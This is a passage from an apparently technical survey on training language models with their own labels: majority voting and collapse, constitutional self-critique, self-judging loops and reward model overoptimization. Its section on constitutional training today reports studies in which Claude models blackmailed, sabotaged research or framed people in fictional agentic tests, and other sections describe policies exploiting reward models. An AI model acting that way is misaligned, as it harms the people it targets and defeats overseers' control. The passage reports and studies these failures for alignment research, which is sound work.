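In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed on mathematics, after about 200 steps. The Intuitor paper reported much better results. Wilson and colleagues calculate from its figures that self-certainty produced 76% to 111% of the gain from reference answers in six settings. These are single scores from each run, so they don't show whether longer training would have reversed the gains.

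### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

Wilson and colleagues explain the early success of voting by looking at a whole batch of questions. In a batch of 64 or more, a question's own label causes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answer to its own question. The overall effect of wrong labels depends on whether their errors push the model in the same direction.

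Larger batches make the errors from voting smaller relative to the useful part of the update. Each question contributes a vector to the update, and the useful parts of these vectors share a direction, while the errors mostly don't. The sum of 256 vectors of length 1 has length 256 if they all point the same way, but typically only about 16, the square root of 256, if their directions are unrelated. In two Qwen3 models and a Llama model, the shared part became larger than the part specific to each question at a batch size of roughly 40 to 65.

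To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared updates computed from majority answers with updates computed from reference answers on five models. After correcting for the noise from a limited number of questions, they estimated that the two had a cosine similarity of 1, within the margin of error. In Qwen3-4B-Base, this held after 20 steps of training on majority answers, when the majority was right on only 35% of the questions.

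They then corrupted the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. One method reversed a share of the rewards at random, and the other reversed the same share by choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

| Approximate share of rewards reversed | Similarity to the correct update, random | Similarity to the correct update, by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
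| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. Errors that follow a common rule do far more damage than random errors at the same rate. Self-certainty produces such errors because it favors confident text on every question. On two Llama models, the similarity between its update and the correct update was only 0.76 and 0.79 after a correction for response length.

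Training on majority answers also corrected some majorities that were wrong at the start. Of 66 difficult test problems with a wrong majority, 13 (20%) had a correct one after 20 steps of training on other problems. Sampling again without this training corrected about 7%.

Although training lasted only 26 steps, voting fell behind reference answers. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on voted labels and to 84.5% after training on reference answers. In an earlier test, doubling the number of questions per batch did not close the gap. The errors from successive steps were also slightly alike, so they built up faster than unrelated errors would.

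Another limitation of the comparison of updates is that it leaves out questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because reference answers give no learning signal there. Voting can still change the model on those questions. When Wilson and colleagues included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the part of the voting update that pointed away from the correct direction grew from 43% to 75% of the correct update's length. The estimated similarity stayed close to 1, so larger batches should still reduce this part.

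This theory suggests how a run could go from early gains to collapse. Once many questions have the same wrong majority answer, such as 0, their errors share a direction and no longer cancel. SRT's batches of 16 questions may also have been too small for much cancellation. But batch size can't be the whole explanation, because training on majority votes also collapsed in experiments by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues with batches of 128.

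### Rephrased questions and slower teachers

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. Most remedies for voting are meant to make it harder for a model's answers to agree when it hasn't solved the problem, but they add no evidence about which answers are right.

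Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested two such remedies. The first uses a separate model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase each question, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. The second uses the majority answer from an EMA teacher as the label. The teacher's weights move 1% of the way toward the student's at each step early in training and 0.01% at the end. If this schedule covers 300 steps, the starting weights still make up about 22% of the final teacher.

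The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the label | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Reference answers | 86.6% | 61.8% | 24.6% |
| Current model's vote | 78.6% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 78.4% | 51.2% | 11.9% |
| Fixed teacher's vote | 78.0% | 51.7% | 15.9% |
| Slowly updated teacher's vote | 80.6% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
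| Slow teacher and rephrasing | 81.6% | 53.8% | 17.7% |

The run with the current model's vote later collapsed, so its scores presumably come from an earlier checkpoint and understate the advantage of a stable method. All the self-labeled runs scored well below training on reference answers on these tests. On the easier GSM8K problems, training with the slow teacher scored 94.0%, compared with 87.2% for training on reference answers. But the starting model scored only 27.8%, and much of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format.

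Pseudo-label accuracy shows why updating the teacher helped. It rose steadily with the slowly updated teacher and stayed nearly flat with the fixed teacher. When the current model's vote supplied the labels, accuracy rose briefly and then fell to almost zero.

Rephrasing kept training stable on MATH but not on DAPO. A model that answers 0 to everything gives matching answers to both versions of a question, so the reward still allows this collapse. On MATH, the extra questions explain only part of the benefit. Models trained with ordinary voting scored 79.8% on MATH-500 with the original questions and 80.2% with both versions, compared with 81.2% when the majority answer to each version was the label for the other.

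The slow teacher protects better against collapse, because a student that starts answering 0 to everything earns little reward until the teacher does the same. But the teacher follows the student, so it may only delay collapse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues saw no collapse in runs of about 300 steps.

### Fixed labels, early stopping and filtering

Labels fixed before training don't change if the model collapses. Shafayat and colleagues stored the starting model's majority answers and trained on those. Training was much more stable than with SRT, and performance was comparable.

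Using the starting model's votes as labels slows learning. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues relabeled a batch with those votes. They were right on 33% of the questions, almost as many as the current model's 35%, but produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current votes. The slower learning is probably acceptable for a trainer who has no reference answers with which to detect a collapse.

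Early stopping works if the trainer has some reference answers. In SRT, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point. If the model answers each problem once, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be about 4 percentage points. That is enough to detect a collapse but not to locate the exact peak, so sampling several answers per problem is better.

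The trainer must also have saved the good checkpoint. Lin continued training from different points in the 200-step run. Training for 20 more steps from step 50 ended at 81%, while training for 20 more steps from step 150 ended at 0%.

Filtering by agreement keeps only the questions on which the model's answers mostly match. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO's questions with the highest agreement and trained on them for three passes without a collapse. The model did about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with reference answers. They also saw no collapse when they trained on the third that the starting model most often got right, though selecting those questions requires reference answers. In that run, the reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to learn. This may explain the stability, so longer training could still cause a collapse.

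Filtering by agreement cannot remove answers that are consistently wrong. The filter should use the starting model's votes, because training can increase agreement on a wrong answer. In the example at the start of this section, the wrong answer has a 50% share before training, so a threshold of 80% agreement would exclude the question. After two updates its share is 88%, and a filter based on the current model would accept the wrong label.

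Rahman and colleagues instead changed the starting model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning, and it then improved when trained on its majority answers. The same preparation without the written reasoning failed. This approach takes far more training than the other remedies, but it helps when the model's common answers are often wrong, a problem that filtering doesn't fix.

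A trainer can detect the worst collapse without reference answers by counting how often the same final answer appears across different questions. If 0 is the majority answer to 3% of questions at the start and to 20% of similar questions later, the model is probably learning to make its answers agree with each other instead of solving the questions. Reading a few responses can confirm this, as it did with the science questions where the model worked out the right result and then answered 0.

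## Self-critique, constitutional training and self-judging

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it can't supply labels for advice, essays or refusals. For these, a trainer can have the model criticize an answer, rewrite it, or choose the better of two. As with voting, the model's judgments may share the faults of its answers.

Most of these methods come from Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues published in 2022. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. They began with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it usually went along with harmful requests. People wrote 16 principles for each of the two training stages, plus a few examples of how to apply them.

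### The two stages

In the first stage, the helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful content. It then criticizes its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it using the critique. It does this four times for each prompt, drawing a new principle each time. The trainer then fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model selects the one that better fits a principle. A preference model, also called a reward model, is then trained on these choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

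| Stage | Text or label | Who produces it | What trains on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers, critiques and revisions | The helpful model | A pretrained model (revisions only) |
| 1 | Answers to ordinary requests | The helpful model | The same pretrained model |
| 2 | Pairs of answers | The stage-one model | The preference model |
| 2 | 182,831 verdicts on harmlessness | A pretrained model, or the helpful model if it reasons first | The preference model |
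| 2 | 135,296 verdicts on helpfulness | People | The preference model |
| 2 | New answers during reinforcement learning | The current policy | The policy itself, using the preference model's scores |

The paper's abstract describes the first stage as fine-tuning "the original model", but its method section specifies a pretrained model. The revisions therefore come from a model closely related to the one trained on them. The feedback model produces its verdicts only once, before reinforcement learning starts. Bai and colleagues suggest collecting new verdicts as the policy changes, but leave that to future work.

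The helpful model could already recognize a harmful answer when asked to look for one, but it didn't use this ability when answering. The principles specify which considerations to apply, but the model itself still judges whether a revision satisfies them.

### One prompt through both stages

One of the paper's prompts is a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The helpful model recommends an app that doesn't exist. The model is then told to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal about this answer, and it replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Told to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against hacking and mentions the legal risk. The training data includes only the request and the new answer, not the first answer, the critique or the principle.

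For the second stage, suppose the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same request. In answer A, the model says only that it can't help. In answer B, it explains the objection and suggests asking the neighbor for a guest password. The feedback model reads both answers, along with a principle for choosing the one a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to the label "A" and 0.6 to "B", which become 0.25 and 0.75 when rescaled to sum to 1.

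These two numbers are the target. A preference model usually turns the difference between two scores, r_B − r_A, into a probability:

probability that B is better = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

A score difference of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, best fits a target of 0.75. A hard target of 1 would push the scores apart without limit. Bai and colleagues found that soft targets worked much better than hard ones.

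In another experiment, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. This made its probabilities almost always close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the targets to between 0.4 and 0.6 solved this. Under the formula above, the target score difference from any single verdict is then no more than about 0.4.

### What the original ablations found

Bai and colleagues scored the answers after each revision with preference models trained on human feedback. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. When they read the answers, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones made only small improvements. They caution that preference models are less reliable at high scores, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

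Their example about stealing from a grocery store suggests that repeated revision doesn't always settle on a better answer. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the second critique describes it as perfect. The third critique is that the response should emphasize the law more. The fourth is that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, although the prompt mentions no children, and the final revision leaves the law out.

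Skipping the critique made small models' revised answers less harmless but hardly affected those of large models. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its original answers. For a large model, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting the answer with an instruction to follow. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, though the team expected this to make the revisions more varied.

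In the final comparison, crowdworkers rated the constitutional models as more harmless than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favors the constitutional models because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had often rewarded evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the new instructions rather than better labels.

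When trained for too long, the models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using many principles instead of one.

### A replication with a small model

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B. Llama first learned to follow instructions from answers written by GPT-4, then wrote its own answers, critiques and revisions. After fine-tuning on about 10,000 revised conversations, it wrote pairs of answers. GPT-4o, a stronger model, chose between the answers in each pair, and Zhang trained Llama on 5,000 of these choices with DPO.

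| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn (out of 10) | 5.28 | 4.28 |

Harmful prompts succeeded about 41% less often, and the average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by about 10%. Zhang attributes the lower score to refusals of toxic questions, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason because MT-Bench mostly covers tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding. More than four-fifths of the loss came from the second turn, so the model may have become worse at continuing a conversation. Bai and colleagues had also mixed ordinary helpful answers into both training stages to protect helpfulness, whereas Zhang describes training only on harmful questions.

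The final model also ended some answers by repeatedly offering further help and wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of Llama's revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned from these to repeat text, including whole sentences. Zhang calls this model collapse, but it differs from the gradual loss of variety over many generations described earlier. Here the model learned a visible flaw in the targets from a single round of training, and a simple filter for repeated text could have removed it.

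Zhang concludes that larger models avoid the problem because they generalize better, and suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. The experiment can't support this conclusion, because Zhang trained no larger model. The comparison is with the 52-billion-parameter model of 2022, which also differed in its starting model, training data, feedback model and reinforcement learning method. That model also picked up stock phrases when trained for too long, but they came from the reward, not from flawed revisions. A fair test would fine-tune a small and a large model on the same revisions, each once with the emojis and once without.

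Zhang's worked example also shows how much the choice between answers depends on the wording of a principle. The prompt is a question about successful bank robbers. One answer is that the question would take too much research, and the other is that robbery is a serious crime. GPT-4o chose the first under a principle that mentioned only toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias. Bai and colleagues had designed their method to avoid this sort of evasive answer.

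### Judging its own answers, round after round

Constitutional AI freezes its verdicts before reinforcement learning. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, instead had each new model judge the answers that would train the next one. In each round:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The current model scores each answer three times on a five-point scale, and the trainer averages the scores.
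4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" starts from Llama 2 70B and reports three iterations. The first used human data, so only the second and third used the model's own verdicts.

| Model | Training data added | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length in characters |
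|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example judgments that matched human rankings | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Second | 3,964 pairs scored by the first model | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third | 6,942 pairs scored by the second model | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The two self-judged rounds made the model a slightly better judge, even though the new pairs contained no examples of judging. Together they raised its agreement with human rankings by 3.0 points. Most of the improvement came from people, through the example judgments, which had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

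The higher win rates are harder to interpret, because GPT-4 chose the winners and answers more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have influenced the results. They also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, which is some evidence of real improvement. But the win rate hardly rose on mathematics and logical reasoning, and accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 35.5% to 31.9%.

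Yuan and colleagues decided when to stop training by having an outside model, Claude 2, compare the latest checkpoint with the previous one on 253 prompts every 200 steps. Letting the model being trained also decide when to stop would be riskier than the procedure they tested.

### Why the gains level off

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually, and later work found two reasons why it does. One is that the better and worse answers become too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four self-judged rounds with Llama 3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The score gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size.

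The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters:

gradient = −β × (1 − σ(r̂)) × (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected))

Here π is the model's probability for an answer, β is a constant, and r̂ measures how much more likely the chosen answer is under the model than under the reference model. The function σ turns r̂ into a number between 0 and 1. If the two answers are nearly the same, the two terms in the last bracket almost cancel, so the pair changes the model very little.

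The figures from Wang, Wang and colleagues show improvement slowing, although they describe the result as a collapse of training. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which Yuan and colleagues also used, rose from 6.0% before the first round to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after successive rounds.

Their main fix is to take the rejected answer from the starting model whenever its worst answer scores below the current model's worst. This raised the final win rate to 29.1%. They also trained a temporary model one step ahead and used it for some of the chosen answers, which reached 29.4% with the same computation. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the frozen starting model for comparison. Its answers keep the pairs distinct but provide no evidence about which answers are good, so the method still depends on the judge.

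The other reason is that the judge stops improving. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a third role, comparing two of its own judgments of the same answer and picking the more accurate one. These choices become training data for the model as a judge. The method also favors the shorter answer when scores are close, which kept answer length almost constant. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

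| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judging with length control | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| With training for the judge | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Training the judge helped, but the model soon became biased when comparing judgments. When two judgments gave different scores, the model preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round. Training on those choices raised the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With most scores near the maximum, the judge could no longer distinguish good answers from slightly better ones. The judge was trained only in the first two rounds.

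Scoring the same stored answers with each new judge is a useful check for any such pipeline. If their average score rises, the judge has become more lenient, so higher scores for new answers don't show that those answers are better.

The self-trained judges were also less accurate than Yuan and colleagues' figure of about 80% might suggest. They agreed with GPT-4's choice between two answers from the starting model only 53% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 80% figure came from human-written answers of varying quality. A self-judging loop has to compare answers by the same model, which are usually closer in quality and harder to rank.

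### How a preference for its own answers compounds

A judge that favors its own writing adds a bias that more samples cannot remove. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models that became better at recognizing their own text through fine-tuning also favored it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that familiarity is the cause, because judges gave higher ratings to text they found more predictable, regardless of who wrote it.

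The judge can favor the most predictable answers even when every answer comes from the same model, which rules out favoring its own answers over another model's.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyze the extreme case, where the reward for an answer is simply the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Each round maximizes this reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the current model. If the training reaches that maximum exactly, the new probabilities are:

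πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) × e^(β log πₜ(y)) = πₜ(y)^(1 + β)

Every round therefore raises each answer's probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results so they add up to 1, which makes likely answers likelier whether or not they are right.

Suppose β is 1 and a wrong answer starts at 50% probability and the right one at 30%, so the wrong answer is 1.67 times as likely. The table shows how this ratio grows depending on which parts of the loop stay frozen. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference model.

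| What stays at the starting model | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and reference | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Judge only | 2.8 | 7.7 | 21 |
| Neither | 2.8 | 60 | 13 million |

A frozen judge gives the wrong answer the same advantage in every round, but a live judge becomes more biased as the model does, so the advantage doubles each round. Real judges also consider a written scoring guide and the content of the answer, so their bias should grow more slowly. But the example shows why using one model to write, judge and learn is riskier than using a fixed judge with the same initial bias.

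Fu and colleagues present their analysis as an explanation of why self-rewarding succeeds. They prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds, and that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per round. However, they count a model as a failure if it gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. Their proof therefore guarantees that the model becomes confident, but not that its answers are correct.

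They measure how poor the start is with κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. In the example, κ is 2, but it can be very large for long answers. If the model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, and κ is about 38,000. In the worst case, one round is unreliable unless n is much larger than κ, so they argue for using several rounds.

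### Keeping the judge sound

The simplest remedy is to use a different judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a model trained to evaluate answers. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did better. But an outside judge has biases too. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, choosing pairs with a 34-billion-parameter reward model gave a win rate of 24.6% after one round, compared with 27.9% for the self-judge, perhaps because the reward model favored long answers.

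*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a method in which the model judges its own answers but also learns from outside evidence. For open-ended requests, the model acts as a critic and compares its answers against written criteria. During reinforcement learning, the trainer also updates the critic using the policy's latest answers to tasks with checkable results. Using recent answers keeps the critic up to date with the policy's current output, and the checks provide a training signal that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment.

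The method relies on good judgment carrying over from checkable tasks to tasks that can't be checked. This is plausible for faults that occur in both, such as a confident explanation that leads to a wrong result. It is less plausible for qualities that no test measures, such as tact in a letter of condolence, because the critic still depends on the written criteria and its own interpretation of them.

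Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use the judge's past verdicts to steady its current ones. The judge compares two answers eight times, giving −1 if it prefers the first answer and +1 if it prefers the second. The label for that pair is then:

label = sign of (average of the current verdicts + average of the stored labels)

Suppose five of the eight current verdicts favor the first answer, for an average of −0.25. If the stored labels are +1, +1, +1 and −1, their average is +0.5. The two averages sum to +0.25, so the label still favors the second answer. Each verdict gets a reward of +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it does not, but all rewards are 0 if the label is 0. The stored labels' average is their sum divided by their number, as in the paper's algorithm. The paper's printed formula is wrong because it divides by one too few.

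A critique gets an extra 0.1 if it matches the label and resembles the judge's other critiques of the same pair. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B on five tests of judging.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Human labels, with reinforcement learning | 72.5 |
| Majority vote of current verdicts | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without stored labels | 70.4 |
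| ConsistRM without current verdicts | 72.3 |
| ConsistRM without the reward for similar critiques | 72.2 |

The stored labels mattered most, and without them the trained judge did slightly worse than the untrained one. This agrees with the results for slowly updated teachers in majority voting, where relying partly on earlier versions of the model also made labels more reliable.

The memory can also preserve mistakes. If the only stored label is a wrong +1, even eight correct verdicts of −1 only cancel it, giving a label of 0. Reversing the label takes at least two passes through the data. Liang and colleagues report that label accuracy rose from 80% to 91.5% by step 320, before two passes were complete. Some of that rise may therefore come from disputed pairs that received a label of 0 and dropped out of the count.

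Human labels helped to select the data, although Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation. They removed every pair that the starting model judged correctly all eight times, which requires knowing the correct verdict. The experiment shows that a judge can improve with few outside labels. But the answers being compared came from a fixed dataset, so the experiment doesn't test a loop in which the judge trains a model and then judges that model's new answers.

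### Constitutional training today

Recent constitutional training at Anthropic still has a model rewrite its own answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on fictional dilemmas in which it works as an agent with a goal and can pursue that goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

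They first had Claude write thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the bad action. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then added an instruction about ethics or transparency when generating the responses, and removed it before training. The best instruction reduced the rate to about 3%. Responses generated this way explained more of the reasons for behaving well. This method is context distillation, which the section on self-distillation covers.

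Another dataset worked as well with far less text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Sonnet 4 wrote the data in several steps:

1. It drafted a user's request based on one part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.
2. It reviewed and improved the request.
3. It answered, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
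4. It reread the whole conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate of bad behavior to about 1%. Without the last step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out the second step made no clear difference. This supports the earlier finding that rewriting with a principle in view produces most of the improvement, and here the rewriting worked without a separate critique.

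Sonnet 4 thus generated its own training targets, and people supplied the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the behavior they wanted to remove. The targets were frozen, so errors in the rewritten answers could not build up over rounds.

They also found a case where the judge seemed to share the model's weakness. Choosing training responses to the test-like dilemmas with the preference model from Claude's ordinary training gave worse results than using a model instructed to look for the bad action. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in these situations. Checking responses for a specific known fault can therefore filter them better than judging their general quality.

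Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced bad behavior on the test but not in a broader automated audit, where the advice data gave the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Language models wrote these texts as ordinary documents rather than conversations with an assistant. Training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The training was less successful at making the model identify with the character in the documents. The model answered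 differently when asked about its own beliefs than when asked what Claude believes.

Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations, so they can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations. They also mainly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and have no systematic evidence of how well the methods work on larger ones. A trainer who uses a model's own revisions should therefore keep some tests that look nothing like the training prompts and not use them to choose or rewrite the data.

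## Keeping a reward model current with the policy it scores

A reward model fitted to human choices doesn't depend on the policy's own judgment, but it becomes less reliable as the policy's answers become less like the ones people compared.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarize Reddit posts with a loop that is still standard:

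1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The trainer fits a reward model to these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly.
5. The new policy writes the next answers, and the loop repeats.

Researchers call this iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Step 3 normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, the formula from the previous section that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer people chose. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a refitted reward model could score every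 answer 3 points higher and express the same preferences. To compare rewards across rounds, a trainer should first subtract each reward model's average score for the starting policy.

In step 4, the policy π maximizes the average of:

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and the average of the logarithm is the current policy's KL divergence from π₀. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on a few outputs and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

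### Overoptimization

To see how far they could trust a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version with KL penalties of different strengths. People then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model predicted further gains while people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

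Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its verdicts trained smaller reward models, and its own score served as the true reward. The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward follows:

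R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
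| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

The reward peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2.5 here, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a reward of 0.99, or 79% of the peak, so with these constants a trainer who uses best-of-n selection loses little by stopping early.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n selection can. Its true reward follows a similar formula, R = d(α − β log d), with different constants. It also needs a larger KL divergence for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It stopped the policy sooner but did not improve the true reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings.

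Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits the results of DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward.

More comparisons delay the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. In the simplest case of their theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the upper bound on the gain from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations of answer quality. That bound stops rising once the KL limit reaches 7.6 with a thousand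 comparisons, or 14.5 with a million. These figures assume ideal selection, so they don't translate directly into settings for reinforcement learning, but they suggest that a thousand times as much data justifies only about twice the divergence.

The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. But all the answers came from one fixed model, so the formula describes a reward model that is never updated.

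### What refreshing can and cannot correct

Gao and colleagues also calculated what refreshing should achieve. Suppose a trainer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final reward is:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reward in a single round peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5. Continuing to d = 17.9 with the same reward model would lower the reward to −2.8, while four rounds of 4.5 each would raise it to 7.2, because under these assumptions every round gains as much as the first. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds become too short, and left the assumptions for later work to examine.

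Refreshing adds only the term β log k and leaves α unchanged. Gao and colleagues associate β mainly with answers outside the training data's range, where a pattern such as "longer is better" may stop being true. They associate part of α with noise in the scores, which makes some answers look better than they are even within that range. By this reasoning, refreshing corrects errors on answers outside the range but not errors caused by noise.

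It also can't correct a question that asks people for the wrong thing. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that some of their policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To explore bad behavior, they had asked crowdworkers to pick the *more* harmful of two answers to provocative prompts, so the data showed what to avoid but not how to answer a sensitive question thoughtfully. More comparisons of the same kind would not have shown that, and the researchers planned to ask for the best answer instead.

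### Early refreshing in practice

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of this method, compared a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs with one repeatedly retrained as the policy improved. Labelers preferred summaries from the policy trained with the retrained reward model 71% of the time. Retraining gave no advantage for continuing a text in a given style, possibly because that task needs very little data.

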